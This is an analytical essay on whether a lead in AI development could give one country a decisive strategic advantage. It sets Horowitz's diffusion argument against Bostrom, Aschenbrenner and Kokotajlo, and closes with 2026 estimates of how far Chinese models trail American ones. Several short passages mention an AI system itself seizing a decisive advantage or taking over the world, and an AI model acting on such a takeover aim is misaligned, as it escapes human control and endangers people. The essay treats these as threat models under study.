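# Horowitz's diffusion objection to claims that an AI race has a decisive winner

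## Horowitz's 2018 argument about how AI spreads between militaries

The diffusion objection is that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably spread to other countries before the leader can turn a head start into lasting control. It draws on political scientist Michael C. Horowitz's 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Many politicians and technologists describe AI development as a race between countries, above all the United States and China, and the objection is aimed at those who think the winner could dominate everyone else. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

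Horowitz joined the University of Pennsylvania in 2007. From April 2022 to August 2024 he worked in the US Defense Department, where he directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to the CV hosted by the University of Pennsylvania (2024). The article was published four years before he started that job.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the disputed outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, in which the holder can effectively counter every move an opponent could make. Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner hold that the first to reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, could gain such an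 advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which Aschenbrenner says a lead of months might be enough if AI progress speeds up sharply.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others, who may buy, copy, steal or independently invent it. First-mover advantage is the benefit of having a technology before rivals do, and it shrinks as they acquire it. How quickly it shrinks depends partly on the kind of technology. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across many industries and improves many other technologies. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) lists the three features economists usually look for: room for continual improvement, a wide range of uses, and strong links with other inventions. Because of those links, the benefits often come late. Factory owners gained very little when they merely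 replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and the big gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

The two sides mostly do not answer each other by name. Horowitz's article came out six years before Aschenbrenner's essay and does not discuss decisive strategic advantage, so the objection is a reconstruction. The article is also more hedged than the short version of the objection suggests. Horowitz wrote mainly about narrow AI, which is built for a limited task such as recognising images or playing the board game Go. He expected narrow applications to matter most to armed forces over the following two decades, and he cited surveys in which researchers' estimates of when more general systems would arrive differed by generations. Those surveys now look dated. The leading AI systems are now general models, so much of the article has to be adapted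 before it applies to them.

### AI as an enabler

Horowitz sorts technologies by their purpose. Engineers design a missile to do damage and a railway to carry things, but electricity has no single purpose and many other technologies use it. He calls technologies like electricity enablers, and counts AI and the internal combustion engine among them. The same sort of algorithm can tag holiday photographs, identify products in a shop or pick out objects in drone footage. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme at the time, aimed to do the last of these. Horowitz also expected armed forces to use AI to steer vehicles and swarms of drones, and to help commanders run a battle.

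If Horowitz is right, AI is a large collection of applications rather than a single thing a country can win. A government can count its submarines and hide their designs, but rivals may find some AI applications easy to copy and others close to impossible. The comparison with electricity does not by itself show which applications are easy to copy or how long copying takes.

Horowitz also distinguishes new technology from military innovation, by which he means a significant change in how an armed force organises itself and fights. Armies first used tanks in the First World War, but the innovation came when Germany combined tanks with other arms in the Second. In 2018 he judged that AI had not reached even the stage of the first tanks, and that no military use of it yet counted as an innovation in his sense. This limits the article, because the theory he applies is about mature military innovations,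 and he says he had to adapt it.

### Adoption capacity theory

Horowitz set out his adoption capacity theory in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that the money and organisational change a military innovation requires determine how fast it spreads and who gains. The money is for buying or building the hardware. The organisational change is in recruiting, training and operations, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's page on the book.

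The cases in *The Diffusion of Military Power* show that high cost tends to protect rich states, while the need to reorganise is more dangerous for whoever is already on top. Nuclear weapons were enormously expensive but required comparatively little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, as Albert Chavez recounts in his review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. With suicide bombing, the obstacle was organisational. Older, previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Battleships fall in between. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, which was much more powerful than any earlier ship, Germany was at first behind but eventually gained ground because it had no large out-of-date fleet to rebuild or abandon.

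Horowitz applies this to AI by asking how a technology changes the way people fight, which organisations can absorb it, and how it spreads. The machine gun illustrates the first question. It helped the attacker when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it produced the trench stalemate of the First World War. A technology can therefore transform war without putting either side ahead. For AI, Horowitz thought that fighting at machine speed and with large swarms of cheap drones might make the quantity of forces important again, after decades in which the leading militaries had bought small quantities of expensive equipment.

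Horowitz expected the organisational difficulty of adopting AI to vary a great deal by application. Project Maven threatened nobody's career, because software that sorts drone footage changes little about the service that uses it. Replacing piloted aircraft with swarms would be harder in an air force run by fighter pilots. His example of resistance is the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, which the US military declined to fund further. He thought the United States was most at risk from such resistance, because people in a leading military find it hard to make the case for disruptive change.

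Horowitz argues that how a technology spreads depends on its unit cost and on whether it has commercial buyers. Companies copy each other for profit and sell across borders, so commercial technologies spread quickly. Technologies with only military uses have fewer buyers and are kept more secret. If they are also expensive and complex, very few states can imitate them.

### Railways, stealth aircraft and carriers

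Railways are Horowitz's main example of a technology that spread quickly. Armies could use them to mass and move troops much faster, but merchants' demand for quick shipping led to dense networks being built around the world, so no country could keep a railway advantage for long.

Horowitz himself gives an example that complicates his argument. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. By the time other armies reorganised, Prussia had beaten France in the war of 1870, a victory that Ding and Dafoe attribute partly to the efficiency of its military telegraph. The method spread more slowly than the equipment, which gave Prussia enough time to win a major war but not to gain permanent control of the continent. Anyone who cites the railway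 case against a decisive winner has to say whether AI will resemble Prussia's victory in the war or its failure to gain that lasting control.

Stealth aircraft are at the opposite extreme. The technology that hides them from radar has no civilian market, is expensive and hard to master, and other states have struggled to reproduce it. But Horowitz calls stealth an outlier, harder to copy than any other military technology of the past few hundred years. Even AI built purely for war might therefore spread more easily than stealth has.

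Horowitz's main example of why organisation matters is the aircraft carrier, which Britain's Royal Navy invented in 1918. The British were the best in the world at battleship warfare, and they saw the carrier as a source of spotter planes to help battleships find their targets. Naval officers in the United States and Japan were less committed to the battleship. They came to use the carrier as a mobile airfield with striking power of its own, which transformed naval warfare.

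Historians give a more complicated account. Jones's *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (2026) describes how the US Navy was itself devoted to the battleship until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In a 1929 exercise the carrier *Saratoga* achieved complete surprise in a mock strike on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 the *Lexington* carried out a simulated air attack on Pearl Harbor. Both times, official evaluators focused on the operational shortcomings. Carriers became the main offensive force by default after the Pacific battleship fleet was lost. The navy then needed until early 1944 to learn how to use several of them together, and it suffered heavy losses in the process. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Design and Organizational Structure* (2024), drawing on the naval historian Norman Friedman, offers another explanation for Britain's decline. It attributes the decline to the 1918 decision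 to put naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, whose leaders had other priorities and left naval aviation short of money.

Both accounts still treat organisation as the deciding factor, so they support Horowitz's general point. But they weaken the contrast between an inflexible inventor and imaginative newcomers, and they show that a rich navy could close an organisational gap in about two years once war forced it to.

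The carrier is weaker evidence that leads are short. Britain lost its lead, but carrier warfare then proved so hard to copy that the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China's navy was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work. Most other countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles that threaten carriers, as Chavez's review notes. The case supports the claim that the inventor may not be the one who benefits. Whoever masters the technology may stay ahead for a very long time, although rivals can look for ways to blunt the advantage without matching it.

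### If military AI grows out of commercial AI

Horowitz considers two scenarios for what kind of technology military AI will turn out to be, but does not predict which will occur.

If military algorithms closely resemble commercial ones, firms everywhere have reason to develop them and copy one another, and governments can draw on those firms. Horowitz imagined that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could be AI leaders, or at least fast followers that adopt a technology soon after someone else invents it. Researchers were publishing their methods, and Google had released its TensorFlow machine-learning software to the public in 2015. Middle powers such as Australia and Canada had a strong incentive to pursue military AI because they had plenty of capital but trouble recruiting soldiers.

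In this scenario, leads are short, and the gap in military capability narrows between the United States and China and between other countries. Horowitz compares it to the rivalry over steel, chemicals and electricity in the late nineteenth century, when several industrial powers competed at once. He considers the space race, in which two governments competed to reach a single goal, a poorer comparison.

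Armies would still be unequal if leads in technology were short. If everyone has systems of about the same quality, they may compete on numbers or on how well they use what they have. Horowitz's example is the Battle of France in 1940. Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won because it had a better idea of how to use them together.

### If military AI depends on secret research or costly computing

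If the most important military uses of AI have no civilian counterpart, a rival would have to steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or work it out from what it could observe. Horowitz thought it quite possible that software for coordinating a whole battle at machine speed would have no civilian counterpart, since no company needs it. Parts of the system might also depend on classified information. Even where a civilian version exists, as with image recognition, a military one has to withstand jamming, hacking and deliberate deception.

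The cost of the computing power used to train and run AI models could have a similar effect even without secrecy. An algorithm is software, and a drone that flies itself may look identical to one with a remote pilot, but training the algorithm takes a great deal of hardware. Running it takes far less. If computing stays too expensive for companies in most countries, the technology will spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage, and innovators will keep their advantage for longer. Horowitz wrote that expensive computing could help "the rich get richer". If computing gets cheaper, more countries can train their own systems.

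In this world, early adopters could gain substantial first-mover advantages. Serious competition would stay among the leading militaries, which he named as the United States, China and Russia, and most countries would fall further behind. The order among those three could still change. For example, power in the Asia-Pacific might shift if China's armed forces developed battle-management algorithms sooner or were more willing to trust them.

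Summaries of the article tend to keep the first scenario and drop the second. Ding and Dafoe are more careful, and note that a levelling of military power is only one of the outcomes Horowitz considers. But they dispute that commercial technology leads to fast military adoption. They argue that general-purpose technologies take decades to spread through armed forces, and that countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most.

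Ding and Dafoe's evidence is the history of electricity. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Russia's army went into the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914 with so little signalling equipment and expertise that the Germans could learn its marching orders. Yet Russia's best submarines at the time were as good as anyone's. From this, Ding and Dafoe argue that general backwardness was not the whole problem. A submarine fleet needed only a fairly narrow group of specialists, whereas electrification needed a whole industry, which Russia lacked. They acknowledge that a single case is limited evidence.

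If they are right, rivals are less likely to draw level soon. A quick and decisive win is also less likely, because the leader has to wait for its own armed forces to absorb the technology too.

### The paragraph on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It is much closer than narrow AI to what Bostrom and Aschenbrenner have in mind. Horowitz discusses it in one paragraph, just before his conclusion. He grants that the idea of a two-country contest may be most pressing for AGI, then says the subject is outside the paper's scope.

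Horowitz adds that being first to AGI would be a separate prize only if the first mover gained something a fast follower could not. That might happen if the winner locked in its economic or military leadership, so that others could never adopt the technology or could do so only when it was too late to matter. The competition would then have an end point. Someone who believes in decisive strategic advantage could accept this argument.

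Horowitz disagrees only in the final sentence. "It seems unlikely, however, that such development would be that discrete," he writes, and he thinks it equally unlikely that one country's lead would be large enough to consolidate before others catch up. His first claim is that AGI will probably arrive gradually, without a clear moment when one country has it and the rest do not. His second depends on whether rivals would need longer to catch up than the leader would need to make its position permanent. A six-month lead could be enough if consolidation takes three months, but would be trivial if it takes ten years.

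Horowitz gives no evidence for either claim. The paragraph's only endnote thanks the researcher Heather Roff for clarifying the point about bilateral competition. Some reasons given earlier in the article, such as commercial incentives and open publication, could support the claims, but he developed them for narrow AI and qualified them with a warning about computing costs. If AGI needs more computing power than most countries can afford, the scenario with longer leads becomes more likely under his framework. The sentence is a reasonable judgement by someone who has studied many cases of military diffusion, but it should not be treated as a finding.

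Horowitz's argument is also not a reply to Bostrom. Much earlier in the article, Horowitz cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the risk that a superintelligent AI might take over the world and perhaps wipe out humanity as an unintended result of its programming. The article does not discuss Bostrom's treatment of a different worry, that a government could use AI to dominate other governments.

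Horowitz's general rule is that how militaries use a technology matters more than the technology itself. In another endnote, he allows that nuclear weapons are "arguably an exception" because of their unique destructive power, though he adds that they may be the exception that proves the rule. According to Chavez's review, his 2010 book had already argued that even rudimentary nuclear weapons confer enormous power. His own work therefore allows for a technology so powerful that its owner does not need to use it especially well. He does not ask whether AGI might be another such technology, and much of the case against a decisive winner depends on the answer.

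### The later essay

Horowitz took a firmer position in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, a 2020 essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. He argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology, developing it first will bring only a limited advantage in most of its uses. He still describes the two scenarios, as two types of military use, but no longer leaves the balance between them open. He says that uses resembling commercial AI are now the most common type, and that specialised military uses, which could bring much larger first-mover advantages, are less frequent.

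Horowitz gives other reasons to expect AI to spread. Knowing that a rival has solved a problem helps a company or government even if the method stays secret, because it shows that a solution exists. Universities around the world were also training more AI programmers, and rivals could use spies to steal technology they could not build themselves.

His point about cost is weaker. He writes that the relative cost of computing power was finally declining, but one of the two sources he cites is an *Economist* article headlined "The cost of training machines is becoming a problem". The barrier for a country trying to match the leader is the total cost of the most advanced system, which can rise even as the price of a given amount of computing falls, because developers use so much more of it.

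Horowitz later gave more weight to the first-mover advantage from AGI. He writes that a general algorithm able to write other algorithms and operate in many domains would give a first mover "a substantial advantage" and would affect the balance of power very differently from narrow AI. This time he cites Bostrom for the worry that first-mover advantages might be calamitously large, and he does not repeat his 2018 judgement that such a lead is unlikely.

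## The case that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive

Bostrom makes his case in "Decisive strategic advantage", a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He accounts for diffusion from the start, writing that a leading project might struggle to stay far ahead if followers can easily copy its ideas. He and Horowitz agree that copying shortens leads, but they differ on whether AI might improve too quickly for followers to catch up by copying.

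### Bostrom's comparison of lead and speed

Bostrom calls the transition to superintelligence a "takeoff". It begins when an AI system roughly matches an ordinary adult and ends when it vastly exceeds humanity's combined intelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours, days or perhaps weeks, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or longer.

Whether one project can dominate depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. In a fast takeoff, the first project almost certainly finishes before any other begins. In a slow one, several projects probably go through the transition together, and none is ever far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

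To estimate how long head starts usually are, he looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
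| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The 36 months for the fusion bomb match the November 1955 date, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one, rather than the 1953 date.

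Bostrom concludes that leads typically last a few months to a few years, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The sample is small, and in every case two superpowers were spending heavily to beat each other. He suggests that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison, because they need no new physical infrastructure. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography several years before academics discovered them in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom wrote that AI research required only a personal computer, but this comparison now fits poorly because the leading systems need enormous data centres, which a rival cannot copy as it would an idea.

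Bostrom lists several forces that narrow a lead. Followers can spy or read published research, and merely knowing that something works encourages them to try it. A government might also tax, seize or break up the leading project. But he thinks these forces can weaken once the gap is large enough. A project that falls too far behind may lack the technology it needs to use the leader's discoveries. A leader that is far enough ahead may also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors.

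### How a small lead could grow

Bostrom expects a fast or moderate takeoff, though he does not rule out a slow one. His reasoning starts from a simple relationship:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Later, the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. Each improvement then increases the effort available for the next one.

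He illustrates this with a system whose capability, *I*, doubles every 18 months while outside researchers supply a constant effort, *c*. He assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion as capability rises, so it equals 1/*I*. Once the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the system keeps getting easier to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, growth is only exponential, and if improvement gets harder quickly enough, growth slows. Bostrom presents the calculation as an illustration and says nobody yet knows how recalcitrance would behave.

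His most useful example for the dispute with Horowitz is a moderate takeoff that lasts a year. The leader starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. A constant six-month lead has therefore produced an enormous gap in capability.

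Horowitz doubted that AGI would arrive as a discrete event, and in this example it does not. Both projects improve continuously, yet the leader reaches superintelligence while the rival has something far weaker. Gradual development alone therefore does not rule out a decisive lead. The final stretch would also have to be slow, or the projects very close together.

### The American nuclear monopoly

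The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom thinks it may still have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to build one. It could have mass-produced bombs and threatened to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike.

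The United States tried a much gentler approach. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly and placed the technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

Bostrom uses the episode to distinguish having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. Conquest by nuclear war would have killed an almost unthinkable number of people. A government that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be much more tempted to act. He adds that an AI system might hold the advantage instead of a government, and might not share a government's caution or its fear of being overthrown by its own members. A country that wins the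 race to superintelligence benefits from this kind of advantage only if it can control what it has built.

It is also unclear whether the US nuclear monopoly was decisive. Readers of Bostrom's book debated this in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

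Either a country can have a decisive advantage and let it lapse, as the first reader holds, or a four-year lead in an extraordinarily destructive weapon was not decisive, as the second holds. On both readings, sole possession of the atomic bomb did not by itself produce domination, so anyone who expects sole possession of superintelligence to do so has to explain why it would be more useful to its owner than the early bomb was.

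### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner offers such an explanation in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He says a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but superintelligence would be different because it would speed up the invention of everything else. Its owner would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. If they worked on weapons, a century of military progress might take less than a decade. At that pace, an army could go from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons soon after.

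He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap would mean in battle. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But he estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

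From this, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq. The leader would have more weapons as well as better ones, because robots in automated factories could build more robots and produce billions of drones. He thinks a lead of only months might suffice if AI progress accelerates sharply enough. Even before its owner had deployed it widely, the first superintelligence might be good enough at hacking to shut down a rival's armed forces.

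He also thinks the leader could probably disarm a nuclear rival. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and missile defences could stop whatever was left. This is his boldest claim, and the Gulf War doesn't support it, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also spent decades building its equipment and training people to use it, whereas the leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario would have to do both in a few years.

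Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could lose its lead. He judged in 2024 that China could make AI chips only two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and noted that in ten years China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American companies to have better algorithms, but thought their security was so poor that China could steal them. He writes that someone could explain the essential methods in a one-hour call. China might even steal the weights, which are a finished model's trained parameters. If it stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. It might then reach superintelligence first by taking less care than the United States.

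This is a stronger claim about diffusion than any Horowitz makes about AGI. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government should lock down the laboratories, so his forecast of a decisive American lead depends on policies that did not exist when he wrote. He also runs an investment fund focused on AI, which gives him a financial interest in people taking rapid progress seriously.

### Multiplying the lead by the speed-up

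To compare these claims, suppose that one country's AI starts making research *s* times faster, and a rival's AI reaches the same speed-up *L* years later. By then, the leader has done *s* × *L* ordinary years of research since its own speed-up began. At a tenfold speed-up, a two-year lead becomes a 20-year gap in technology, and a three-month lead becomes a gap of two and a half years.

| Lead on the calendar | Gap at 3 times normal speed | Gap at 10 times | Gap at 100 times |
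|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 2 years | 6 years | 20 years | 200 years |

A century of progress in slightly less than a decade is a speed-up of a little more than ten times. At that rate, a leader would need a head start of about two or three years to open a gap of 20 to 30 years, like the one in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would produce a gap of only about ten years. For a three-month lead to produce a 20-year gap, research would have to go 80 times faster. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months would be decisive therefore depends on a jump in what the AI itself can do, such as hacking, rather than on a general acceleration of weapons research.

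The calculation assumes that the speed-up lasts for the whole period and applies to military research. AI might speed up programming a great deal and flight tests very little. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow things down, but still thinks the leader would have a decisive advantage.

It also assumes that the rival works at the old speed until its own AI catches up. If the rival starts two years behind but steals the automated researcher on the first day, it too works ten times faster and can cover two years of research in about ten weeks. The gap in technology stays at two years instead of growing to 20, and the lead on the calendar shrinks from two years to about ten weeks. The outcome therefore depends much more on when the rival gets the speed-up than on how far behind it was at the start.

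Finally, the calculation assumes that new designs become working forces as quickly as they are produced. A leader might have 20 years' worth of new designs after two years, but if its factories and training schools have not sped up, it has had only two years to build the weapons and teach people to use them. Aschenbrenner's answer is robot factories. The leader might also choose to give up some of its lead. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe.

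### Kokotajlo on gradual progress

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that gradual progress does not rule out a decisive lead. For the sake of argument, he accepts a prediction he attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still puts the chance that a single AI project could take over the world at 30 percent or more.

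Kokotajlo first argues that a 30-year lead would have been decisive at several points in the past 300 years. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to 30 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

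Kokotajlo then explains how one project could get that far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Each project can use all public discoveries plus the ones it keeps secret, so the project with the most secrets can draw on the most discoveries. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology from spreading, but he thinks an AI project leaks less than a whole economy and has to keep its secrets for only a few years. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Some of his figures are loose. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, more than he assumed at the start.

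In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later said that he had made a more serious mistake in the argument by confusing a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the leader gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time. Public research would act like that wind if it supplied 90 percent of a project's new ideas. Keeping a three-year lead while everything speeds up tenfold would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one was in the twentieth century.

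This correction helps Horowitz's side, because it shows that shared progress shortens a lead even if nobody steals anything. But how much it helps depends on how much of the progress is shared. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. He also quotes Christiano, whose views had inspired much of the opposition, as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Christiano's doubts were about smaller groups such as companies. A decisive lead is therefore more plausible in a contest between the United States and China than in the case Kokotajlo originally defended.

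### Who holds the view in 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a milder version. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors, and he wants companies to slow down. But in a passage that the education writer Stefan Bauschard quotes in *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei warns that if China led in AI, projects associated with its Communist Party would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. He does not say there that this dominance would be worldwide, as Bostrom's term requires. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long.

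Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. His company, Anthropic, had similarly argued in May, in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, that democracies must lead, while acknowledging that Chinese models were not far behind.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American lead lies more in having about nine times as much compute as China than in being a few months ahead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If Parrack is right, China would not get the same speed-up even if it copied every American algorithm.

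## Whether rivals can catch up before a lead matters

In tests from 2026, the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. This gap is shorter than the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive, but it could still matter if AI made research much faster.

### How far Chinese models trail

The technology writer Dan Wang puts the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026. Earlier that year, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Neither explains how he reached his figure, but the organisations that test models do explain theirs.

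The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. From 2023 to December 2025 the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model that led the index in that period was American.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from exam design, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

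Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then compares each Chinese model with American models of similar ability. In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that newer Chinese model with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

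Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared only the hacking ability of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with that of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier.

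The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

| Source | Date | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Index combining many tests | 7 months on average |
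| Graylin | 2026 | Not stated | 2 to 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on nine tests | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Wang | November 2026 | Not stated | 6 to 9 months |

### Why the estimates differ

How far behind V4 Pro appears depends largely on who chooses the tests. The results DeepSeek chose to report implied that it was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some whose questions are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

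CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but the British results for hacking are similar. Graylin may have relied on scores like DeepSeek's, since he writes that Chinese models launched around the Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American models.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October. These differences in performance scores do not translate directly into months. When two models both score above 90 percent on a test, a small difference can represent a lot of progress.

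The number of months a score gap represents also depends on how fast the leading score is rising. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight points on its index, or four months. But it also estimated that the leading score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months.

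All these tests leave out models that companies have not released or shared with testers. Anthropic, for example, offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April. The true American lead could therefore be longer than the public one, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

### How AI reaches rivals

Open-weight models spread fastest, but at present they mainly spread Chinese AI to other countries. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese companies cannot download them. A country with no AI industry, if it had the hardware to run GLM-5.2, could download it as soon as it came out and have a system about six months behind the leading American models. AISI points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because people keep and share copies.

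Graylin says that Alibaba gives models away to sell cloud computing and that DeepSeek does it to attract researchers. This is close to the commercial spread that Horowitz expected to keep leads short. But commercial motives can change, and Anthropic says Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

Published research is another of Horowitz's conditions for fast diffusion. Graylin says that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that Chinese labs usually describe their methods in detail when they release a model, so American companies can learn from them too. Publishing results without methods can also help rivals. When OpenAI published a record of its models' progress in November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI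 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

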